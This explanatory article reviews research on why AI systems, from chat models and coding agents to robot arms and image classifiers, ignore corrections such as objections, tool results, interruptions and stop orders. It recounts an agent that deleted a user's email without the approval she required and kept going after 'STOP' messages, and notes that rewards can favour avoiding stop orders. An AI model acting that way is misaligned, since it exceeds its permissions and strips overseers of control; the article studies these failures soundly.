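# Why AI models ignore kinds of correction they never met in training

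## What is a correction channel, and when does a model ignore one?

People often need to change what an AI system is doing after it has started. A radiologist may see that a diagnostic model has misread an X-ray, or a programmer may want an automated assistant to stop before it deletes the wrong files. Most of these systems learn their behaviour from examples and scores, and much of that training contains no corrections. A model may therefore ignore kinds of correction that were absent from its training.

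*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes a small example in which two leading commercial language models each wrote a long explanation of why a statement about the price of a pencil follows from a pair of equations. When the user then typed "be concise", one model shortened its explanation to a few sentences. The other replied that it would keep its responses concise but did not rewrite the explanation.

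As Klissarov and colleagues point out, the unhelpful model took the user's words as a setting for later answers. That is a poor guess about what the user wanted, though not an unreasonable one, and it is a different fault from ignoring the user.

A correction channel is a way for a person or a trusted source to change what a model is doing after it has started. To describe one, you need to know who writes to it, where the correction enters the system, and what it should change. The table lists six channels. An "agent" is a model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code runner, and reading what they return.

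| Channel | Who writes to it | Where it enters | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten concept | An expert, such as a radiologist | A value inside the model's computation | The final prediction |
| User message | The user | The conversation, after an answer | The next answer |
| Tool result | A program the agent called | The agent's record of its task | The agent's conclusion or next step |
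| File edit | A user working on the same files | The files, which the agent later reads | The agent's plan, which should keep the edit |
| Interruption | The user | The middle of the model's reasoning or task | The rest of that work |
| Stop order | The user or operator | A message to a running agent | Everything: the agent should do no more |

People use these channels constantly. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. Users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. (The programmers had opted in to logging, so they may not be typical.)

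### Why the definition has three parts

It matters who writes a correction, because not everyone has the authority to correct a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes instructions as coming from OpenAI, developers and users, each with an authority level. Web pages may also contain instructions, some of them malicious, and OpenAI trains its coding agents to resist the malicious ones, according to its *GPT-5-Codex system card*. Over-acceptance, the opposite error to ignoring a correction, is following one that is wrong or that comes from someone without the authority to give it.

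A model that responds well to correction through one channel may respond badly through another. In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same feedback by different routes. In one condition it came as a new message. In another, a helper model edited the faulty sentence in the earlier answer and deleted whatever depended on it, and the original model continued from there. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B began at 10% correct. After nine rounds it had reached 46% with messages and 69% with edits. Finding and rewriting the faulty sentence already helps the model a lot, so Choi and colleagues also tried pasting the edited answer into an ordinary message, which gave 61%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the editing, but some came solely from where the text was placed.

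Whether correcting an image classifier has any effect can depend entirely on where the correction enters. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, such as whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur, and then predict the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. If a radiologist notices that the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that value, and the model will use the corrected value to predict severity. This is called an intervention. If a network instead predicts severity straight from the image and produces the concepts only as a side output, overwriting the bone spur value does not change the predicted severity.

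We can tell whether a model has responded correctly to a correction only if we have some expectation of what should change. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models partway through their reasoning with an order to answer at once, a request to hurry, or new facts about the problem. An order to answer at once should end the reasoning, while new facts should change the answer and may well make the reasoning longer. Web agents face similarly varied interruptions, which *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) sorts into additions, revisions and retractions.

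*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents, counts a message as pushback when the user corrects, interrupts or redirects the agent because of what it did. A message that gives the agent information it could not have had doesn't count as pushback, but it still uses a correction channel, because the agent should act differently after reading it.

### Four failures that look alike

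A correction can fail for at least four reasons, but they usually look the same to the user, who objects and then sees the model do what it was going to do anyway.

1. The correction never reached the model.
2. The correction reached the model, and the model misunderstood it.
3. The model understood the correction, and behaved just as it would have without it.
4. The model understood the correction and rejected it for a reason.

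Strictly speaking, a model ignores a correction only if it understands the correction and the correction has no effect. Understanding here can mean just that the model could restate the correction accurately if asked. A classifier doesn't understand corrections even in that sense, so when someone overwrites one of its concepts, the only questions are whether the new value reaches the part of the network that computes the answer and whether the answer then changes.

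One incident shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which she writes "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent keeps running commands. She eventually ran to the computer itself.

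Yue said her original instruction was lost in compaction, a step in which the software shortens an agent's record when it grows too long for the model to process. If that is right, the model can hardly have ignored the instruction. But that compaction does not explain why the agent kept deleting after she sent orders to stop. Perhaps the orders sat in a queue until the agent finished its turn, or perhaps the model received them and carried on. The screenshot is consistent with either explanation. Asking the agent did not help much. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue asked whether it remembered the rule about approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Her question had just supplied the rule, so any model could have given that answer, whether or not the rule was still in its record during the deletions.

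Rejection is easier to see, at least in models that write out their reasoning. In one case from Wu and colleagues, a programming task gave a range of scores starting at 0, and an update partway through changed the start to 1. The model quoted the update, noticed that it contradicted the original task, and went back and forth about which to believe. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt. They then added a few sentences, phrased as the model's own thoughts, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions but only reduced it on harder ones. The result suggests that mistrust was part of the problem, although the added sentences also told the model to update its reasoning, which could explain some of the improvement.

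A single conversation can contain more than one failure. Klissarov and colleagues print a transcript in which Gemini 2.5 Flash gets a differential equation wrong and a teacher model points to the faulty assumption. Gemini defends its answer with a mistaken argument, then, after another, more detailed hint, repeats the answer with no reasoning. Klissarov and colleagues say that the model simply disregards the feedback. The second reply seems a better example of ignoring feedback than the first, which looks more like rejection.

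Models can also ignore tool results. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a model that had to find the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point of a curve. The code it ran returned the correct value, 17, but the model answered 18. Xu and colleagues label such cases "Tool Ignored" and attribute at least 15% of errors to them in every combination of model and dataset they examined. The label covers any case in which a model sticks to its own reasoning despite a correct tool result, so it includes reasoned rejections as well as strict ignoring.

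The clearest sign that a correction had no effect is an unchanged answer. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On coding problems, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. They did not check whether the models that repeated an answer had understood the feedback.

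A changed answer does not prove that the model used the correction. In another task from Yen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side hustles, with instructions to decline off-topic questions, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. It answered, then received feedback that it should have declined. GPT-5.2 kept arguing the point in all five attempts and changed only the side hustle it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. Yen and colleagues found that, of 842 revisions from several models, 22% met none of the outstanding feedback and 44% met all of it. Many of the revisions that met all of it still failed, often because they had broken something that worked before. In those cases the model used the correction but was not good enough at the task.

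### How training works

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights so that the outputs score better. The gradient gives how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the score, and a training step adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score.

A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as problems paired with good solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and a program or a judge gives it a number called the reward. Training then makes the choices in well-rewarded rollouts more likely.

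Much reinforcement learning is single-turn. The model answers once, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Because nobody corrects the model during the episode, its reward never depends on how it responds to correction. The alternative is practice, which means training episodes in which corrections arrive through a channel and the model's score depends on what it does next. In the version that Klissarov and colleagues use, a teacher comments after each wrong answer, and the model earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer before the turns run out and 0 otherwise.

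Pretraining somewhat complicates the distinction between corrections a model has met in training and those it hasn't. Web text includes many exchanges in which people correct one another, and a model learns something about how people give and receive corrections by predicting that text. But pretraining scores the model on predicting other people's replies, not on how it handles corrections to its own work.

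### Two versions of the claim

The claim has a strong form, that a correction has no effect without practice, and a weak form, that practice increases the effect. People easily confuse the two, but quite different evidence would refute each.

To refute the strong form, it is enough to find one model whose behaviour improves because of a valid correction through a channel it has had no practice on. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that strong models often fix a wrong answer even when the feedback is irrelevant to the mistake, apparently by solving the problem again from scratch. A test therefore has to compare the corrected attempt with a second attempt made without useful correction. On a benchmark of specialist reasoning, Yen and colleagues found that fresh, independent attempts met 36.5% of the requirements that the first attempt had failed. The figure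 was 34.4% when the model was told only that it had failed, and 73.8% when it received critiques from a model that could see the marking scheme. The correction explains that larger improvement, but the result does not refute the strong form, because these commercial and open-weight models may have had plenty of practice with such corrections before anyone tested them.

The concept classifiers are a better test, since their whole training is on record. None of the training recipes that Koh and colleagues compared included an episode in which someone overwrote a concept, yet accuracy rose when they corrected concepts afterwards. As a universal rule, then, the strong form is false. It could still be true of particular channels and particular models, and that is the version worth testing. (A correction can also backfire. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) defines a measure for cases in which the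 record of a failed action makes a small model more likely to repeat it. That is an effect, strictly speaking, but hardly one that anybody wants.)

Refuting the weak form requires a controlled comparison between two copies of one model. Both get the same amount of training on the same tasks, but only one copy's training includes corrections. If valid corrections then help both copies equally, practice has added nothing on that channel. Klissarov and colleagues ran roughly this kind of comparison, with single-turn reinforcement learning as the control. The test also needs some wrong corrections, because a model that had learned to agree with every objection would seem responsive as long as the objections were right.

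## Why would training leave a correction with no effect?

A training step changes a weight only if the change would have improved the score on the current examples. A correction that arrives after training therefore depends on weights that may never have been trained to respond to it. Training can leave a correction with no effect in at least five ways. Training may give no signal about the correction, or the rest of the input may make it redundant. The network may contain a path around it. The reward may not depend on it. Or the correction may get through but leave the model in a situation unlike any in its training.

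### No learning signal

A very small model might compute y = w1·x + w2·c, where x is the ordinary input, c is the correction, y is the output, and w1 and w2 are weights. If the training loss is the squared error (y − t)², where t is the right answer, the gradient on w2 is 2(y − t)·c. If nobody corrects the model during training, c is 0 in every example, so the gradient on w2 is also 0, however wrong the answers are. w2 therefore keeps its starting value, usually a small random number.

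If that number was 0.01, setting c to 1 later moves the output by 0.01, and nobody will notice. If it was −0.3, the correction has a visible effect, possibly in the wrong direction. So a lack of practice really makes the effect arbitrary, not zero. (Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step. In that case w2 drifts towards 0, and the correction does end up with no effect.)

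Large models avoid some of this because they rarely keep separate weights for corrections. A language model processes an objection with the same weights it uses for all other text. In the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, a correction overwrites a concept value that the network used throughout training, which helps explain why those corrections worked without training on them. A correction channel is most likely to get no training signal at all when it has its own input that stays empty until someone uses it.

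### Redundancy

Now suppose that c does vary in training, but always equals x. If the right answer is 2x, any weights w1 and w2 that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. If someone later sets c to a value other than x, the weights w1 = 2 and w2 = 0 still give 2x, so the change has no effect, while w1 = 0 and w2 = 2 give 2c. Which pair training finds depends on the starting weights and, in larger networks, on which input is easier to use.

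This matters because a correction is precisely a case in which one input disagrees with the rest.

Some robotics models receive a camera image v and an instruction l, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and produce an action a. They are trained on demonstrations by human operators, who often repeat one task in one scene, so the image may reveal the instruction and make it redundant. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets an upper limit on how much the instruction can then affect the action.

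Write H(l | v) for the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, measured in bits. Write H(l | a, v) for what remains after seeing the action as well. The information that instruction and action share, given the image, is the difference between the two:

I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v)

Uncertainty is never negative, so the shared information is at most H(l | v). Shared information is symmetric, so it also measures how much reading the instruction helps to predict the demonstrator's action. The model's training score depends on how well it predicts that action.

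Suppose a scene appears with one instruction 99% of the time and with another 1% of the time. The entropy of the instruction given the scene is then H(l | v) = −0.99·log₂(0.99) − 0.01·log₂(0.01), or about 0.08 bits. If the two instructions are equally common, it is 1 bit, about twelve times as much. With ten equally common instructions, it is about 3.3 bits.

A model can still learn to depend on the instruction when H(l | v) is close to 0, although redundancy removes most of the pressure to do so. Lian and colleagues go too far in concluding that ordinary imitation cannot teach this dependence. The bound is an average over the data, and in the rare 1% of cases a model that uses the instruction avoids a large error, so some training signal remains. The bound also describes the data, not the trained model, and a model may depend on an input more than its data require, as the small model does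 with w1 = 0 and w2 = 2.

### A bypass

A bypass is a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the place where corrections enter. Corrections lose the most effect when a network with a bypass is trained on redundant data. In the small model, x has its own route to the output through w1. If that route is removed, training on the same redundant data will push w2 to 2, because the output then depends only on c.

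An image classifier has a bypass if it can read the image directly as well as through its concepts. A language model has a similar bypass when it can copy its earlier answer from the conversation. Engineers can sometimes remove a bypass, but they can't simply cut a robot's path from image to action, because the robot needs its camera to find the bowl.

### A reward that does not depend on the correction

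A model may receive corrections during reinforcement learning and still learn nothing from them. Suppose a user objects to each answer, but the judge scores only the answer given before the objection. The model revises its answer 30% of the time and defends it 70% of the time, and the reward is 1 either way.

Each rollout in which the model revises its answer makes revising a little more likely, and each rollout in which it defends its answer makes defending a little more likely. In the standard method, the size of each update is the reward times the probability of the reply the model did not give. If the model revises 30% of the time and both replies earn a reward of 1, the average update is 0.3 × 0.7 toward revising and 0.7 × 0.3 toward defending. These cancel, so on average the model keeps its existing habit. Single-turn training is the extreme case because the episode ends before anyone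 can object.

Rewards can also make a model less responsive to correction. If a stop order prevents the model from earning the reward for finishing a task, training may favour ways of avoiding the order.

### An unfamiliar situation

People correct a system once a task is under way, often after something has gone wrong. The model may process the correction properly and still be unable to continue from that point. For example, most of a robot's training demonstrations begin with the arm in its rest position, and few, if any, begin with the arm halfway across the table, holding a can of soup the user no longer wants.

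To fix this, the model would need practice acting from the middle of an abandoned task, or some way to return to a position covered in its training. More training on what corrections mean wouldn't help.

### Do robots read their instructions?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) offer the best test of redundancy, because researchers can count how many instructions go with each scene. Engineers usually build a VLA by training a model already pretrained on images and text to imitate demonstrations. Many VLAs also include an extra network, called an "action expert", that produces the robot arm's movements.

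Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instructions hidden. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, against 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. They also compared the two kinds of model on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. In three of the groups, each scene goes with one task, and the model without instructions scored 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0%, close to the 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% of the model with instructions. In the fourth group, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene. The model without instructions scored 9.8% there, about what it would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random, while the model with instructions scored 97.4%.

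This fits the bound well. The normal model's 97.4% matters as much as the collapse because it shows that the same recipe taught the model to use instructions when the scene left the task open. The experiment can't show whether a model that received instructions ignores them in the easy scenes, since the comparison model never received any.

Testing this requires removing the instruction after training. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) did this with five VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The table gives success rates for four of them on LIBERO-Object, where the scene reveals the task, and on LIBERO-Goal, where it does not.

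| Model | Object, true instruction | Object, no instruction | Goal, true instruction | Goal, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

Every model in the table tolerates a missing instruction better when the scene reveals the task, but the amount varies widely. Without the instruction, the fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% success on LIBERO-Object to no successes in 500 attempts. If the redundancy between scene and instruction alone explained that tolerance, five models facing the same scenes would not differ so much.

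If performance drops when the instruction is removed, that doesn't prove the model was using the instruction's meaning. An empty instruction is unfamiliar, and may disrupt a model that needs only some instruction to be present, whatever its content. π0.5 seems to be such a model. When Grant and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction but kept the scene fixed, they found no significant change in where the arm ended up.

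When π0.5 was told not to do its task, it still completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts (96.7%). With the ordinary instruction, it completed 26 of 30 (86.7%) in the same series of runs. The difference is probably due to chance, but the prohibition plainly didn't stop the robot.

Grant and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In each of the five VLAs, the probe identified the kind of instruction the model had received, such as a normal one, an empty one or a prohibition, with over 99% accuracy. So the prohibition did reach the network, but it didn't stop the model from continuing.

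That doesn't show that the model understood the prohibition, because a probe might detect the words "do not" even if the model hadn't connected them to stopping. The demonstrations show people doing tasks, so a prohibition may never have appeared in the robot's training. In that case, redundancy is only part of the explanation, and π0.5 may have treated the prohibition as an odd version of the usual instruction.

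A cleaner test keeps the instruction familiar and changes the image. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on short movements in a stated direction, such as lowering an object. The image and the instruction always agreed in training. When tested with the matching image, the model moved in the stated direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% with no image and to 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction. Random movement would give 50%, so when the image and the instruction conflicted, the model followed the image more often than not.

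### Can training make robots depend on the instruction?

If the image gives away the instruction, one remedy is to change how the model learns from the same data. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, start from the fact that a demonstration of T frames has T images and T actions but only one instruction. They split the model in two, using Bayes' rule:

probability of a, given v and l ∝ (probability of a, given v) × (probability of l, given v and a)

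The first factor is a prior, which proposes movements that make sense in the scene. The second is a likelihood, which favours the movements that fit the instruction. If the image alone predicts the instruction, the likelihood is about the same for every likely movement, so only the prior affects which one is chosen. Xu and colleagues therefore train the prior first, without language, and then train the likelihood to choose among its proposals.

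LangForce, a method from Lian and colleagues, runs the same model twice on each example. It adds 64 tokens that gather information for the action network. In one run these tokens come before the instruction, so they can draw only on the image, and in the other they come after it. An extra term in the training score favours action information that makes the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. On SimplerEnv, a simulation of four tabletop tasks, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%.

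That gain is hard to interpret, because a robot can often complete such tasks without reading the instruction. LIBERO-PRO is more informative. It changes LIBERO's tasks by either naming a different object from the same scene in the instruction, or swapping the objects' positions and keeping the instruction the same. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on LIBERO-PRO, including its own, which trains the action expert without language before adding the instructions. The table shows each method's success rate, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

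| Method | Instruction names another object | Objects swap places |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% |
| LangForce | 21% | 7% |
| APT | 18% | 20% |
| APT, also training the vision-language part | 28% | 27% |

LangForce makes the robot more sensitive to a changed instruction, but it performs worse than π0.5 when only the objects move. Xu and colleagues suggest that the method makes actions depend so heavily on words that the model neglects visual input. APT avoids that trade-off, although even its best version fails almost three times out of four.

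The models in the table differ in more than their training method, so the table is not a controlled comparison. To make one, Xu and colleagues trained their own network with and without the first stage on a separate set of pick-and-place tasks. The first stage raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84% and with unseen containers from 66% to 92%.

LangForce and APT both make models depend more on language without new demonstrations or new instructions. The data don't change, so the information bound doesn't either. Ignoring a redundant instruction is therefore one of several possible solutions, and a different training procedure can produce another.

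The other remedy is to make the instruction less redundant. Lin and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, described each one in words, and pretrained a model on them without images. This left the arm's position as the only clue to the instruction. Compared with no pretraining, a mixture of this data and ordinary demonstrations raised success by 17.8 percentage points on one simulated benchmark, 3.4 on LIBERO, and 45 on real-robot tasks.

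### From instructions to corrections

Almost all of this robot evidence concerns ignored initial instructions rather than later corrections, so it only suggests by analogy that redundancy causes models to ignore corrections. The analogy is fairly close because a spoken correction usually enters a VLA through the same text input as the initial instruction. But a model that has learned to respond to its first instruction may still fail to respond to a later one.

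Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested corrections directly in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*. They collected simulated episodes in which a VLA failed, then had another model watch each failure and write a sentence or two on what to do differently. They reran each episode from the same starting point in three ways: with no correction but a new random seed, with the correction, and with an inverted correction that gave the opposite advice.

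Three general-purpose VLAs recovered from 28.2% of their failures on a plain retry, 12.8% with the correction, and 11.8% with an inverted correction. The plain retry had an unfair advantage because the corrected runs kept the random seed that had just failed. The comparison between the correction and the inverted correction doesn't have this flaw, and the robot did almost equally well with either. LangForce recovered from 5 of 84 failures (6.0%) with the correction and 1 (1.2%) with the inverted correction. It is more sensitive to initial instructions, but it showed no clear ability to use corrections.

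Low attention to the added text doesn't seem to fully explain why the corrections didn't clearly help. Park and colleagues measured how much attention each model gave to the correction compared with the original instruction. The ratio ranged from 0.41 to 1.03, and the corrections gave no clear benefit even where it was close to 1.

Park and colleagues then changed only the training instructions. Each episode originally had a single instruction. They added a sentence for each segment describing how the arm moves, about 273,000 sentences in all. A control copy of each model had the same amount of training on the original instructions. To test whether the models responded to corrections, they compared the arm's path under a correction with its path under the opposite correction. The two paths differed in the right direction about 53% of the time in the control models (chance is 50%) and about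 84% of the time in the models trained with the added sentences.

This is close to the controlled comparison needed to test the weak form of the claim, and it supports the claim. But the added sentences describe what the demonstrator was about to do anyway, so this isn't quite practice with corrections.

The benefit was also narrow. The retrained models recovered from 12.1% of their failures when given corrections, compared with 5.9% for the controls, but plain retries still did better, at 14.4%. Park and colleagues then built tasks that a robot can complete properly only by following a detail in the instruction, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. When the retrained models managed to grasp the carrot, they held the correct end 35% of the time, which is no better than chance. On a task with an invisible barrier, no successful attempt took the path described in the instruction. Most of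 the added training sentences described directions of movement, and hardly any mentioned parts of objects. The models had learned to respond only to the kind of guidance included in their training.

### When the robot has already started

The clearest evidence for the problem of unfamiliar situations comes from *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, in which Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction while a simulated robot was working. Across 13 versions of current VLAs, average success fell from 95.8% on the original object tasks to 1.6% when the instruction switched to a different object partway through.

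That contrast overstates the effect of the interruption. Some VLAs can't follow a changed instruction in these scenes even when they have it from the start, as the LIBERO-PRO results show. Jiang and colleagues controlled for this in a smaller test, using one scene and tasks that two models, π0 and π0.5, always completed when given the new instruction at the start. Once the arm had grasped the first object, neither model switched to another object in any of five attempts. Both succeeded in all ten attempts when the instruction changed only the destination, so the arm was already holding the right object.

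Whether the models followed a new instruction depended heavily on the arm's position. If the arm started where it was when the instruction changed, π0.5 and another model, DM0.5, always touched the nearer of the two objects first, whatever the instruction. Jiang and colleagues then moved the arm to a neutral posture and left the objects in place. From there, DM0.5 went to the named object in all 40 cases, and π0.5 did so in 29 of 40. The models could evidently interpret the new instruction, at least most of the time, but could not act on it from the arm's original position.

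Redundancy may well contribute here too. In the demonstrations, an arm reaching for the soup nearly always belongs to an episode about soup, so a model can infer the task from the arm's posture as well as from the scene.

Jiang and colleagues tested a simple fix that requires no training, a script that opens the gripper and moves the arm back before the model continues. When the robot was already holding the wrong object, this raised success from 1 in 50 to 19 in 50 for π0.5, and from 4 in 50 to 24 in 50 for DM0.5. It also dropped the object in 49 of 50 trials with each model, so it would be unsuitable for fragile objects. When only the destination had changed, the same reset made π0.5 somewhat worse because it undid useful progress.

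A robot can also seem to accept a correction that it has only postponed. In one task, the instruction changed from soup to cream cheese. Given enough time, DM0.5 placed the cream cheese in all 15 attempts, but each time it put the soup in the basket first. Anyone who checked only the final state would count these attempts as successes.

### Robots that have practised

Spoken corrections have worked on robots before, in systems whose training included them. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called OLAF. The user stops the robot and says what it should have done, such as move left to pick up the tomato sauce. A language model then chooses the best match from a list of possible movements. OLAF replaces what the robot did just before the stop with that movement, and retrains the robot on the result. Average success rose by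 20.0%, or by 17.8% with spoken corrections alone. But OLAF teaches the robot not to repeat a mistake, which is different from teaching it to respond while the mistake is happening.

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) did both in *Yell At Your Robot*. Their robot has a high-level model that issues commands in words and a low-level model that carries them out. A person can interrupt with a spoken command, which temporarily replaces the high-level model's command. The low-level model had trained on many such commands, including small corrections like "move the left arm towards me". The data for packing a bag alone held 1,200 different commands. Many commands fit the same scene, so the image did not determine the command and H(l | v) was high.

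Live corrections raised success by 25 to 50 percentage points across the stages of packing a bag, by 30 to 45 when preparing trail mix, and by 15 to 25 when cleaning a plate. Shi and colleagues then retrained the high-level model on the recorded corrections, and the robot kept much of the gain without live corrections. These results show that a robot trained on correction commands can respond well to them. They don't show how much that training helped, because the study had no comparison with a low-level model trained without such commands.

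More recent systems are deliberately trained to handle new instructions partway through a task. VITA-E (2025) creates examples of interruption by inserting a new message, such as "Stop!", at a random point in an existing demonstration. SwitchVLA (2025) trains a robot to change tasks partway through, taking into account what the arm is touching, and ReSteer (2026) generates extra training data to make robots easier to redirect. Jiang and colleagues mention both but include neither among the 13 versions they tested, so their results apply to robots without this kind of training.

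Other researchers avoid the problem by having a general vision-language model interpret corrections and pick the robot's next action from a list. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), a user looking at a screwdriver says "Take a bigger one", and the system switches to a driver with a larger bit. The model doesn't have to produce the arm's movements, so it can rely on what it learned from text.

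### What language models have already met

Pretraining text is full of people correcting one another, so a language model may have had little practice with a kind of correction, but it can't have had none. To predict such text, a model has to learn, for example, that the text after "no, it's 17" often contains the number 17.

This exposure weakens some of the five causes more than others. The weights that process an objection have certainly received a training signal, and objections in text are rarely redundant, because they usually add new information. But people who are corrected online often defend themselves, so defending a mistake and fixing it can both be good predictions of what comes next.

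How often a model meets a correction in training depends partly on the channel the correction comes through. Objections in conversation are common in ordinary text. Records of a program's output contradicting someone's expectation are less common, though they appear in bug reports and technical forums. Text that shows an automated agent stopping halfway through a task because it was told to was presumably rare until recently. No document shows a person overwriting a value inside the model's own computation.

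Vision-language-action models (VLAs) suggest that earlier exposure to corrections in text may not be enough to make a model follow them. Most VLAs start from models trained on plenty of text in which people say "do not" and others stop. After π0.5 was trained on robot demonstrations, a probe could still tell a prohibition from an ordinary instruction inside the model, but the arm went ahead with the task anyway.

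## Do image classifiers accept corrections better after practising them?

Researchers have compared several kinds of image classifier trained with and without practice at accepting corrections. Practice usually helps, but the benefit ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of a correction's effect. Practice can also make a classifier more vulnerable to wrong corrections.

### From photograph to species

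Most of the experiments use CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues selected 112 yes-or-no concepts from its labels, about features such as wing colour and beak shape, and built a concept bottleneck model from two networks. The first takes a photograph and outputs a value for each concept, often a probability. The second takes only those values and outputs a score for each species. For birds, the second network is a single layer, so a species' score is a weighted sum of the concept values.

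Suppose the photograph shows a raven, which looks much like a crow but is larger. The first network correctly identifies the black wings and black beak, but gives "medium-sized" a probability of 0.8 and "large" only 0.2. For simplicity, assume "medium-sized" adds 4 times its probability to the crow's score, "large" adds 4 times its probability to the raven's, and everything else is equal. The crow scores 3.2 and the raven 0.8. If these are the only two candidates, the model gives the crow a 92% chance.

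An expert who can see that the bird is large sets "large" to 1 and "medium-sized" to 0. Only the second network runs again. It uses the corrected values to recompute the scores as 0 for the crow and 4 for the raven, which raises the raven's chance from 8% to 98%.

The "expert" in these experiments is a program that copies the right values from the dataset. CUB makes corrections look more effective than they would be in practice, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A full set of correct labels therefore identifies the species exactly, whereas a real birdwatcher can only report what the photograph shows.

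### How well do corrections work without practice?

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two networks. In joint training, they learn together. In sequential training, the first network learns to predict concepts, and the second learns from those predictions. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept values instead.

Independent training gives the second network the same inputs it would get if an expert had corrected every concept. This amounts to practising corrections, even though nobody overwrites a concept during training, so only the joint and sequential models can show that corrections work without practice.

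Corrections do improve accuracy. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy on CUB as they corrected an increasing number of randomly chosen concepts. A jointly trained model's accuracy rose from 75.0% with no corrections to 83.2% with a quarter of the concepts corrected and 96.4% with all of them corrected.

The other two methods let us see the effect of practice, because they train the first network in the same way and differ only in what the second learns from. Only the independent model's second network trains on true concept values. With every concept corrected, the sequential model's accuracy rose from 53.4% to 82.8%, and the independent model's from 60.3% to 99.0%. The second network evidently makes better use of true values if it has trained on them.

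This advantage disappeared on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. Eight yes-or-no attributes define 256 classes of face, but the models receive labels for only six. Correct values for all six still leave four possible classes, so a model that classifies from those six alone can't do much better than guess among the four, however much it has practised with corrections. With all six corrected, the sequential model reached 31.0% accuracy and the independent model 29.4%.

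Without practice, accurate corrections can even make a model less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested a jointly trained model that passes on raw scores instead of probabilities, using a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. Its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 56.3% when they corrected half the concepts, and recovered only to 65.3% when they corrected them all. The results varied a lot between training runs. The corrections probably erased extra information about the bird that the raw scores had come to carry.

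Corrections also take a lot of work, even when they help. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* that an ordinary model needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph to raise its accuracy on CUB from about 68% to 90%. Few experts would have the patience to make that many, so it matters whether training can make each correction more effective.

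### Two vectors for each concept

A single number per concept leaves no proper place for anything the list of concepts omits. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept two vectors (lists of numbers) instead. One vector, v⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, v⁻, represents it as absent. The network computes both afresh for each image, along with the probability p that the concept is present. It then passes a mixture of the two to the final layer, which predicts the species:

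mixture = p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻

If p is 0.1, the mixture is one-tenth v⁺ and nine-tenths v⁻. An expert who can see that the concept is present sets p to 1, and the mixture becomes v⁺ alone, which can still carry other information about the image. That information helps a lot on CelebA, where the six concepts don't fully determine the answer.

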